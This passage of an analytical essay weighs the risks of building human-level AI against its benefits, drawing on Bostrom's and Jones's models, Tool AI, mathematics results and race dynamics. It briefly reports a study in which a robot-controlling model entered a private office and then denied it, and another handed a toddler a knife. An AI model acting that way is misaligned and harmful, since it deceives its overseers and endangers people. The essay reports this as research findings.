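The original 97% threshold for launching now or never is high largely because a year of life centuries away counts as much as next year. Discounting gives less weight to years further away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a 1,400-year life is worth only about 33 undiscounted years and a 40-year life about 18, so the threshold drops to 44%.

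The better life would be after launch, the stronger the case for launching early, because delay postpones the improvement. Discounting otherwise favours a later launch, but if the improvement is large enough it favours an earlier one, since impatient people want the good life quickly. But when the risk is falling by 10% a year and the discount rate is 3%, even an infinitely good life wouldn't justify launching immediately at a risk above about 34%, because waiting would give people a greater chance of getting it.

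Diminishing returns mean that ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise have 30 than to someone who would otherwise have 1,390. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom assumes a moderate degree of this caution, based on research in health economics, and it lengthens most waits a little. Even so, in the middle column the launch would go ahead with a 21% chance of killing everyone.

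Bostrom concludes that even with these changes, waits should usually be modest. That is fair for the first two columns. In the third, where safety research makes little progress, a 3% discount rate changes the answer from no wait to 29 years, and people can reasonably disagree about whether to discount at all.

The best launch date also differs between people. The old and the sick may not live to see a later, safer launch, and people whose lives are miserable have less to lose. Many theories of justice give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, and Bostrom argues that this favours launching earlier. An opponent could reply that people who reach about seventy have had a full life, and that the young deserve priority because they haven't. This "full cup" view would delay the launch considerably. Bostrom rejects it, suspecting that people undervalue late life because it now comes with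 illness and loneliness. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In the scenarios so far, safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom thinks it would improve fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI but before they deploy it widely, because researchers could then test the system itself and use it to help with their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after developers have the system, at 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly from then on. The best pause before deployment is often between a few months and a few years. For example, if AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50% and falls at 5% a year until then, the best pause is 1.3 years.

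He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means getting to the capability quickly, then being ready to slow down before full deployment. If the decision-maker in that example could also speed up development, the best plan would be to build AGI immediately and launch it 3.7 years earlier than in the default case without a pause.

This advice depends on the burst of safety progress, whose size Bostrom assumes rather than measures. His rates would cut the risk by about half in the first 1.3 years. If having the finished system helped less than that, or if developers deployed it without using the time for safety work, hurrying would give up years of earlier safety work for little benefit. Similarly, in a further model, safety tests that can delay or hasten the launch improve the expected outcome in all eight of his scenarios, but only if the people in charge act on the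 results.

Bostrom also warns that an attempt to pause could backfire, for example by moving the work into military programmes or by becoming a permanent ban. He says his models don't support any particular policy on their own.

### When future generations count

Bostrom left the impersonal view for later work, but his *Astronomical Waste* (2003) had already argued that even very long delays can be best on that view if they make extinction less likely. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. A century's delay would shorten that future by a ten-millionth, whereas one percentage point of extinction risk would shorten it by a hundredth on average, as much as a delay of ten million years.

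When what matters is whether civilisation survives, the hazard of waiting in the waiting rule becomes the background risk that something other than AI destroys it. If, for illustration, that risk is 0.1% a year and a successful launch would end it, the launch level is 0.001/(0.001 + k). The next table starts from a 50% risk and compares this rule with the one for people alive today.

| Rate at which risk falls | Counting only people alive today | Counting the whole future |
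|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | Wait 3 years, launch at 2.4% | Wait 6 years, launch at 0.1% |
| k = 0.1 | Wait 9.5 years, launch at 19% | Wait 39 years, launch at 1% |
| k = 0.01 | Launch now at 50% | Wait 170 years, launch at 9% |

The views differ most when safety research is slow, where they support opposite choices. If the background risk were 1% a year, the 39-year wait would shrink to 17 years. A 39-year wait would be a heavy sacrifice for people alive today, since more than six in ten of them would die before the launch, according to Bostrom's mortality figures. Both views involve large losses, and they differ mainly over whose losses to accept.

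### Growth against extinction

Bostrom's prize is mostly extra life. Many builders promise wealth as well, and Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much extinction risk that would be worth. Jones is an economist at Stanford. In his first model, society chooses how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but also has a fixed yearly chance of killing everyone. It should keep going until

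value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk.

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and consumption per person is about $40,000, so the left side is now about 6. With a yearly risk of 1%, the right side is 10, and society should run the AI until people are rich enough for the left side to reach 10. With a yearly risk of 2%, the right side is only 5, so life is already too valuable and society shouldn't start. Jones calls these two risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show how sensitive the answer is.

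How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks, which economists call the curvature of utility and measure with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of life then rises slowly, so society should run the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accept a total extinction risk of about one in three. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much well-being as the one before. Society should then stop after 4.5 years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%.

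Jones's second model treats the decision as a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people have a 1% yearly risk of death. With AI, everyone may die at the outset. If they don't, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately, and AI may also halve the yearly risk of death, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking.

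| Curvature of utility | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and halved mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ close to 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ = 2, even infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7%, because well-being has a ceiling. If being dead scores 0, an average American's well-being scores 6 today and can never exceed 7 at any level of wealth. Going from 6 to 7 justifies at most a one-in-seven risk of death. Ordinary growth would bring people part of the way anyway, which halves the acceptable risk. Jones finds the near-unlimited tolerance for risk at γ = 1 unappealing, and notes that a large literature in economics focuses on higher values.

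Unlike extra money, which is worth less the more people have, longer life is in the same units as the risk of death. If γ is 2 or 3, faster growth alone would justify a risk of 2–5%, while faster growth with halved mortality would justify about 27–29%. If that is right, the promise of abundance is a much weaker reason to risk everyone's life than the promise of cures.

Jones and Bostrom also agree more than it appears from their headline numbers. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year in this model. With that discount and Jones's lifespans of 100 and 200 years, Bostrom's threshold would be 25%, close to Jones's figures for γ of 2 or 3. The rise from 25% to 97% comes almost entirely from assuming much longer lives and not discounting them.

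One of Jones's results seems to contradict the case for patience on the impersonal view. When he discounts the future much less, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption with γ = 2 falls from 7% to 3%. But if AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk jumps to 91%, because all later generations would live longer too. This result depends on treating the decision as now or never. If later generations could get the same longer lives from a safer system built in 2080, they would lose very little if we refused the gamble today. Jones acknowledges that he leaves out delay and investment in safety. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to allow for a pause and, after later correcting an error in the code, found that pausing is best in some cases.

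Jones also points out that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and for them his thresholds are too high.

### What people want besides more years

Haggstrom doubts that most people want what Bostrom's models maximise. He imagines asking an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He doesn't think they would accept even 1%, and he expects them to dismiss the question as crazy. Haggstrom considers it paternalistic to reply that such people misunderstand their own interests, and he can't accept that paternalism when it might lead to everyone's death. His prediction is a plausible guess, but he cites no survey. He also faults Bostrom for not mentioning consent,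 which is a separate issue from whether the odds are good.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on the online version of Bostrom's paper that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's own wishes. People want their children to be happy, the world to go on, and perhaps to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that the patient still makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform it. This reply is a good defence of doing the calculation, but it also means that the result is only advice to someone who wants what the calculation measures. A woman who wants no more than a normal lifespan can set m₁ equal to m₀ in the formula. Launching is then worth a risk of up to 50% if it would make her life twice as good, and no risk if it wouldn't improve it. Jones's results suggest that money alone would not make a comfortable life twice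 as good.

Bostrom argues that a grandmother might want a later launch for her grandson's sake, while he might want an earlier one for hers, so their preferences might roughly cancel out. This seems hasty, because many grandparents would give up their own last years to spare a child a serious risk, and few would want the child to take that risk for them. Haggstrom adds that the argument covers only relatives already alive, whereas he also cares about later generations.

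Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, pressed this point hardest. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally, and spend far more on current amenities than on, say, managing nuclear waste. But people can care less about the future than the present and still care whether humanity survives.

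The case for a quick launch depends on giving future generations almost no weight, which fairly few people seem to do. Another reader recalculated Bostrom's model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, purely self-interested people should wait 8 months and could then expect to live about 1,120 more years. The more generous people would wait 11 years, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 6%, and could still expect about 1,008 more years.

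### Whether the benefits would arrive

The 1,400 years are an assumption, which Bostrom says he picked somewhat arbitrarily to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. The argument holds even with considerable doubt about that number. Suppose a successful superintelligence had only a one-in-ten chance of bringing such long lives, and people would otherwise get their usual 40 years. They could then expect 176 years on average after a successful launch, and the threshold would still be 77%.

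Bostrom's argument is much more vulnerable to doubts about who would benefit. If only 3,000 billionaires got the treatment, the world's average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours, which would justify almost no risk. Bostrom discusses how the best launch date differs between rich and poor, but his models assume that everyone who survives a successful launch gets the longer life. A company that relied on his argument would therefore need to show how the treatment would reach poor people in countries such as Malawi.

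The models also assume that failure would kill everyone, but the actual outcome could be better or worse. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate a higher chance of building one. One of his readers worried about a worse outcome, in which those who control the AI keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the hoped-for years would be good, the highest acceptable risk would drop from the original 97% to about 49%.

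### Other ways to live longer

Bostrom remarks that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone dies. That is true of everyone now alive if medicine makes no great advances without it. But ordinary research and narrower AI might also lengthen lives. In the illustration above, if they raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80, the best wait with k = 0.1 would grow from 9.5 years to nearly 16.

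Bostrom accepts the principle and gives a more extreme example. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch, when the risk would be minimal. Fewer people would die in those 50 years than in ten years at present rates. A reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the pace of safety research in great detail. Bostrom replied that progress on ageing has been slow, and that civilisation might suffer a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic in the meantime. He agreed, however, that better longevity medicine would be a good way to make a longer wait worthwhile. So even someone who cares only about people alive today has a reason to fund research on ageing before risking the launch of superintelligence, since every year it adds to their lives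 reduces what they would lose by waiting for a safer launch.

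## Would narrower AI serve the same purposes?

A good end doesn't justify a dangerous means if a safer one would achieve it about as well. Doctors follow this rule when they try tablets before surgery, and many courts apply a version of it when a government restricts a right. Under this test of necessity, only benefits that safer AI couldn't supply count in favor of human-level AI.

The availability of narrower AI can greatly change how much risk is acceptable in developing human-level AI. In one illustration from Bostrom's model, a superintelligence that raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60 would be worth a risk of up to 33%. If narrower AI would raise it to 55 years without that risk, the highest acceptable risk falls to 1 − 55/60, or about 8%. But if superintelligence would raise it to 1,400 years, the same alternative lowers the threshold only from 97% to 96%. Whether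 human-level AI is necessary therefore matters most to people who expect moderate benefits from it. People who expect enormous benefits still have to show that nothing safer would bring them too.

To be an adequate alternative, narrower AI must be feasible to build and serve the same purpose, with any delay or loss of quality worth accepting for the extra safety.

### Is intelligence what the world lacks?

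In *AGI*, the philosopher and chess grandmaster Jonathan Rowson (2026) thinks that while people worry about giving AI systems the right goals, they have already chosen the wrong goal for AI by trying to make it general. He doubts that most of the world's major problems come from a lack of general intelligence. He blames delusion, greed, perverse incentives and status-seeking, among other things, and expects more intelligence to amplify these faults. He makes a tentative exception for medicine, where incurable diseases and complex diagnoses might require open-ended reasoning.

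Rowson is right about some problems, since nobody needs a more intelligent machine to work out that a homeless family needs a home. But technology can sometimes get around a human fault without correcting it. Cheap solar panels cut emissions even if their buyers only want lower bills. Medicine is also a large exception, because it is the purpose AI developers have argued for most fully.

Hanna and Bender make a similar complaint about specific promises. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has suggested that AI can solve traffic problems and homelessness, and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt has said that AGI will solve climate change. Hanna and Bender object that people who make such promises assume a program that is good at one thing, such as predicting words, can also fill gaps in social services or do science on its own. They call AGI a cover for abandoning the social contract,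 because expecting a machine to bring abundance gives people an excuse to neglect other useful work. Their doubts about science look much weaker after the mathematical results of 2026, but a model that can prove theorems still can't make a city build housing for homeless people.

### Six traps for researchers

*Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* objects to organising the field around AGI and describes six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is what the paper calls the illusion of consensus, in which researchers who share the word may assume that they share a goal. Another is bad science, because vague goals leave it unclear what would refute a claim and let researchers present accidental findings as things they set out to test. A third is treating political or ethical choices, such as which abilities are worth building, as purely technical.

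The paper describes a "goal lottery", in which money, luck or fashion determines what researchers aim for. For example, they chase top scores on popular benchmarks, although these scores are often poor measures of how well a system works in practice. Normalized exclusion means leaving out the communities and academic disciplines that a system would affect. Few universities can afford the computing power for AGI research, so companies have a large advantage in setting its goals.

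The remaining trap, generality debt, is the most relevant to necessity. Developers can rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for, much as programmers put off tidying their code. A hospital can test X-ray-reading software on X-rays, but if it buys a system that is supposed to do everything, somebody still has to find out whether it can be trusted with prescriptions, perhaps only after the purchase.

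The paper recommends setting many specific goals and having a wider range of people choose them. It acknowledges that a better definition of AGI might avoid the traps. But people often adopt AGI as a goal because they want one unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific goals. If the field must have a single goal, the paper proposes "supporting and benefiting human beings".

That goal is at least as vague as AGI. More importantly, the traps suggest that researchers chose AGI as a goal badly, not that a general system would be useless. The paper itself notes that the field neglected deep learning, the method behind today's AI, for decades. That is a good argument for pursuing several approaches at once, and general systems could be one of them.

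### Tool AI

In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a ban on AI systems that fully combine autonomy, generality and high capability. He thinks the danger comes from that combination. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. The Go program AlphaGo was extremely capable but narrow, and a small language model is general but weak. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous than those with only one, and Aguirre would allow them with great care.

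He calls what remains "Tool AI". It is broader than narrow AI because it includes smart, general "oracles" that answer questions but don't act. It could also include composite systems, in which people supervise several AI components and ordinary programs working together. People would make the key decisions. If a tool did act by itself, its makers would have to guarantee the limits on what it could do by estimating the probability of failure and justifying that estimate. Engineers already do this in other safety-critical fields.

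Ideally, the reason to trust an AI system would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut it down. Engineers can now prove only simple properties of short programs, but Aguirre hopes that AI will extend the method. This looks more realistic now that AI can prove very hard theorems. But somebody still has to state the property exactly, and "people remain in control" is much harder to define than "the program stops when someone presses the button".

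Aguirre thinks that Tool AI could supply nearly everything people want from AI. He writes that medicine doesn't need a server farm full of digital geniuses, because it already has human researchers who would gain enormously from powerful tools. The futurist David Wood also wrote in *A bump on the road* (2024) that "utility AI is all that we need", though he offered little evidence. Aguirre admits that cures would take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost". He replies that if people wait until AGI is safe, "almost everyone" will still benefit, whereas a mistake made in a hurry could be irreversible. That is a fair reply if the wait is short, but at present rates about 620 million people would die over ten years.

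Keeping AI tools from becoming agents may also be difficult. Programmers have turned chatbots into agents largely by connecting them to other software and letting them act repeatedly on their own output. A customer could do the same to an oracle, so a ban on autonomy would have to cover how people use a model as well as how companies build it. Aguirre claims only that society can "probably, in principle" manage such tools.

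Tool AI can't serve every purpose. Someone who wants machines to take over nearly all work, or to succeed humanity, needs them to be both general and autonomous. People who dislike these purposes can't object that human-level AI is unnecessary for them, so they have to argue against the purposes themselves.

### The Turing Trap

Even safe AI can do harm if its makers build it for the wrong purpose. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing a machine by whether it could imitate a person in conversation. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that too many people have since tried to make machines imitate humans instead of using them to extend what humans can do.

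A machine that copies a worker's skills competes with her, so her employer has little reason to pay her more than the machine costs. A machine that lets her do something new makes her time more valuable. For example, a builder will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. Jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, and demand for flights grew so much that airlines employed more pilots.

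Workers whom employers need can insist on a share of what they produce, and being needed also gives them political influence. If machines replaced them, governments could still redistribute the wealth, but the people receiving it would depend on whoever controlled the machines. This is the trap, because people who have lost their bargaining power can't easily get it back. Brynjolfsson compares it with free trade, where economists proposed that the winners should compensate the losers, but the winners didn't do so once they had gained power.

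He also argues that imitation produces less wealth. If the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, including herding, pottery and bloodletting, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and free pottery, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services, and 60% of people now work in occupations that didn't exist in 1940.

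Brynjolfsson thinks the incentives favour imitation anyway. Researchers like a target they know is achievable, and managers find it easy to replace a person with a machine one task at a time. Taxes also favour imitation. If two companies each earn a billion dollars, but one employs a thousand people and the other employs none, the second generates much less tax. In 2021 the top US federal tax rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. He would correct such imbalances and fund training, but he doesn't want to slow the technology down.

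The Daedalus example is a good argument against machines that only copy existing jobs, but human-level AI could both invent the vaccine and run the factory that makes it, so it needn't produce less value than AI that extends human abilities. But displaced workers would lose even more bargaining power, because they couldn't move into new occupations if machines could do those too.

Whether AI extends or replaces people also depends partly on the customer. The same model can help a translator finish twice as many books or let her publisher replace her. Aguirre still expects large job losses under his proposal, so choosing Tool AI wouldn't by itself avoid the trap.

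### What generality adds

Supporters of general systems reply that breadth is useful in itself. A general system may be able to apply what it learns in one field to another, and it may cope better with unexpected events. Brynjolfsson accepts this and says that narrow systems "founder when unexpected problems arise".

A general system may also be cheaper than many narrow ones. If the general system cost $1 billion to build and each narrow one cost $20 million, the general system would be cheaper for anyone who needed more than 50 narrow ones. These figures are illustrative and leave out the cost of testing the general system in each field.

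A general system can also combine knowledge from different fields. A town planning for floods needs to know about rivers, property law and bus routes. With a separate system for each, somebody has to know which one to ask, and notice if the evacuation route crosses land that the plan would flood. People do this work now and could continue to do it with better tools, though more slowly than a general system would.

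### Mathematics

Mathematics provided strong evidence for generality in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI says the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that nobody had trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem. According to Quanta Magazine, the model used ideas from a distant field, the kind of combination that supporters of generality promise. People still contributed, and mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

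In October OpenAI released 372 more results at once. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), called the day one of the biggest in mathematical history. One result proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is extremely hard for any computer. Another shows that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory.

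The results were also cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that they took ChatGPT Pro roughly three hours of thinking on average, which *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly to cost $100 to $1,000. The latter adds that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so about one attempt in eleven produced a result. In November an Anthropic researcher used the company's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Within days, Anthropic and OpenAI had each proved another conjecture that researchers had long considered a warm-up for P versus NP (Aaronson, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026).

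These results make it hard to argue that mathematics needs specialised AI. But they don't show that it needs human-level AI either, because they came from models that still fail at many ordinary tasks. They also don't require a machine that acts in the world, since a proof is a text that people or a narrow program such as Lean can check before anyone relies on it. Mathematics is therefore good evidence for the general oracles that Aguirre would allow.

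More proofs don't automatically bring more understanding. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards proving the Unique Games Conjecture, but she found the AI's paper so badly written that she needed AI help to read it. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians learned little when OpenAI's model solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Kovac, in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, adds that practical uses may be years away, if they come at all.

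### Robots

Robots are a harder test of whether skills transfer, because a language model learns mostly from text and images. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), general models controlled a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes for each task, with different rooms and lighting, so memorising the practice rooms would not have been enough.

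General models are already overtaking some specialised ones. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second among robot-control systems, ahead of every system designed for robots. But robots are still slow, the smartest systems cost the most, and no system can yet do most of the tasks that Playground tracks on real robots.

An October test was less favourable to the general models. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* that four of them beat specialised systems at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised model at complicated movements such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until the testers told it to use the handles.

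Safe behaviour seems to transfer between fields less well than skill does. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations. When the models only wrote about the situations, they nearly always behaved well. When they controlled a simulated robot, one model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Another entered a private office and then denied it in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected it had been there. The experiments were designed to provoke failures, so real robots would probably fail less often. Still, if good behaviour in one field is weak evidence of good behaviour in another, developers have to test a general system separately in each field, which reduces the savings from building one system instead of several.

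### A general model with one job

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is a mixed case because Microsoft built it on general language models but uses it only for diagnosis. It asks questions, orders tests and then names the disease. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports a fairer comparison with doctors than the company's earlier one, because the doctors could use reference materials. The system was right in 83% of very hard cases and the doctors in 36%. In more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the doctors 47%.

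The gap is smaller than before but still large. The cases were simulated, so the study doesn't show how well the system would work with real patients, who may be frightened and forget to mention symptoms. But it is good evidence that a general model can be very useful in medicine even if it isn't allowed to do anything else.

The choice between narrow and general AI is complicated by products that are narrow for their users but depend on companies that train general models. A hospital's diagnostic tool can be one of these. A better general model would probably make a better diagnostic tool, so hospitals that want only diagnosis may end up paying for more general AI. A government that wanted to limit generality would need to decide whether its rules covered the product or the underlying model.

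### From a hypothesis to an approved drug

Curing a disease usually means getting a drug through a series of steps, and general ability would help more with some than with others.

| Step | Where general ability could help | What it can't shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Find a cause to target, such as a protein | Connecting genetics, chemistry and patients' records | Collecting data that nobody has yet |
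| Design a molecule | Less, since specialised software already does this | Making and testing samples |
| Test it in cells and animals | Choosing better experiments | The time that cells and animals take to respond |
| Phase 1 trial, for safety in a few people | Predicting side effects | Watching for side effects |
| Phase 2 trial, for the dose and first signs of benefit | Picking patients likely to respond | The time the disease takes to change |
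| Phase 3 trial, a large comparison | Finding patients and analysing results | Treating and following many people |
| Regulator's review | Preparing documents and answering questions | The regulator's need for real evidence |

Insilico Medicine used AI built for drug discovery to find rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The first patient in its Phase 3 trial received the drug on 9 September 2026. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. Rentosertib is the best evidence so far that specialised AI can produce a serious candidate for a cure, though many drugs fail in Phase 3. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well, and a cleverer AI arriving in 2027 couldn't do much to speed that up.

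Suppose the laboratory steps take five years and the trials and review take seven. Narrower tools that halved the laboratory work would reduce the total from 12 years to 9.5. Amodei's country of geniuses might do that work ten times faster, which would reduce the total to 7.5 years, two years less than with the narrower tools. If every death in the world were preventable, a two-year delay would lead to about 124 million deaths, or 1.5% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, an extra catastrophe risk of more than about 1.5% would therefore lead to more deaths on average than saving two years would prevent.

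General ability would be much more useful if nobody had a good hypothesis. Researchers could wait decades for one, and a system that connected findings from distant fields might end that wait, as OpenAI's model did with the Erdős problem. General ability might also help researchers choose better drugs to test. If one drug in ten succeeded in trials, and a better understanding of the disease raised that to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many treatments, even if each trial took as long as before.

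Medicine gives a reason to build AI with broad knowledge and strong reasoning, but a much weaker reason to let it act on its own, because a model can suggest a drug target or explain why earlier drugs failed while researchers decide what to test. Autonomous laboratories would save some more time before trials begin, but patients in a trial of a lung drug would still have to take it for months before anyone knew whether it was protecting their lungs.

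## Is it a justification that others will build it anyway?

Suppose the company planning the dam learns that a second company, with a worse safety record, will flood the same valley if the first withdraws. The villagers would lose their homes either way, so the first company could argue that the villagers would be safer below its dam, even if the region didn't need the electricity. Many developers similarly defend building human-level AI because they expect somebody to build it whatever they do, and they think it will go better if careful people take part. Someone who believes narrower tools could supply most cures can still accept this defence, because one company's restraint wouldn't stop the others.

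### The current versions

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that refusing to build AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that developers can build it safely. His company, Anthropic, likewise writes in its policy work that "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic at a US Senate hearing, urged the government to deny China advanced chips and the tools for making them.

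Governments use a version of this argument too. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how, around 2021 and 2022, a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI turned into a worry that China would reach AGI first. American policy then aimed both to help US companies pursue AGI and to slow China down.

The feared rival can be an organization rather than a foreign state. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, worries about "para-governmental and pure-for-profit organizations" that already pursue AGI more or less unhindered. He considers this an important reason for people with better intentions not to hold back too much.

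### When joining helps

The defence depends on three premises:

- Other developers will succeed even if the careful one stays out.
- By taking part, the careful developer makes the outcome safer, either because it may lead or because others copy its precautions.
- It doesn't speed up the race so much that the added haste cancels this gain.

Suppose that if a careful developer stays out, its rival will build the system with a 20% risk of catastrophe. If the careful developer joins, each has an even chance of leading. The careful developer would run a 10% risk, but competition would push the rival's risk up to 25%, so joining would lower the overall risk only slightly, to 17.5%. If the race makes both hurry more, adding five percentage points to each risk, the overall risk becomes 22.5% and joining does harm.

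| What the careful developer does | Risk if it leads | Risk if the rival leads | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | – | 20% | 20% |
| Joins | 10% | 25% | 17.5% |
| Joins, and haste adds five points | 15% | 30% | 22.5% |
| The same, but the rival copies precautions worth ten points | 15% | 20% | 17.5% |

If the careful developer has an even chance of leading, it does more harm than good once the haste it causes adds more than 2.5 percentage points of risk. If that haste adds five points, the developer needs more than a two-thirds chance of leading to do more good than harm.

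The developer also has to be right that it is more careful than its rival. If it joins without adding further haste but is no more careful, the risk is 25% whoever leads, which is higher than if it hadn't joined. It would have to be more than two-thirds sure that it is more careful before joining lowered the expected risk. Few companies think of themselves as the careless one, so a company's sincere belief that it is more careful isn't much evidence.

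If superintelligence is about equally dangerous whoever builds it, a careful developer gains nothing by building it first. Amodei seems to accept this, since he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The argument that others will build it anyway can therefore help only a developer who already has a good reply to the objection that nobody yet knows how to build it safely.

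### How close the rivals are

Recent comparisons strongly support the claim that other developers are close behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best models anyone can download and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind. Kimi had looked even closer in October. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Kimi scored 55 on another index, above models from OpenAI and Google and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gap could be wider.

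China is much further behind in computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of rooftop cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They put it at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, and they expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei, and think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030.

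The gap in model quality can be only three months despite a fourteenfold gap between the largest data centres, because training a single model doesn't require the largest one. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong that Anthropic has disclosed training most of its 2026 models with no more than 10²⁶ operations. If each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in practice, Horinger could do that in about two weeks. A shortage of chips would still limit how many experiments a Chinese developer could run before training and how many customers it could serve afterwards. The shortage may also matter more from now on. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months as American restrictions tighten.

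These figures support the argument better for a company than for a country. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI and Google would carry on with models about as good. But for the same reason, its closure wouldn't give China the lead. A company that cites authoritarian states to justify its work has to explain why its American competitors couldn't stay ahead of those states without its help. It could probably make a better case by arguing that it is more careful than those competitors, but that argument isn't about China.

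AI developers close behind a leader also benefit from its work. They learn which methods are effective, and some train their models on a stronger model's answers, a practice known as distillation. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If a leader's knowledge is that valuable to its rivals, they would probably slow down without a leader to follow. How much is unclear, but a 93-day lag behind a leader that is still advancing doesn't show that they would reach human-level AI 93 days after everyone else stopped.

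### Whether the careful developer adds to the race

Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure makes others adopt them. He says this works best for the leading company, but acknowledges that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

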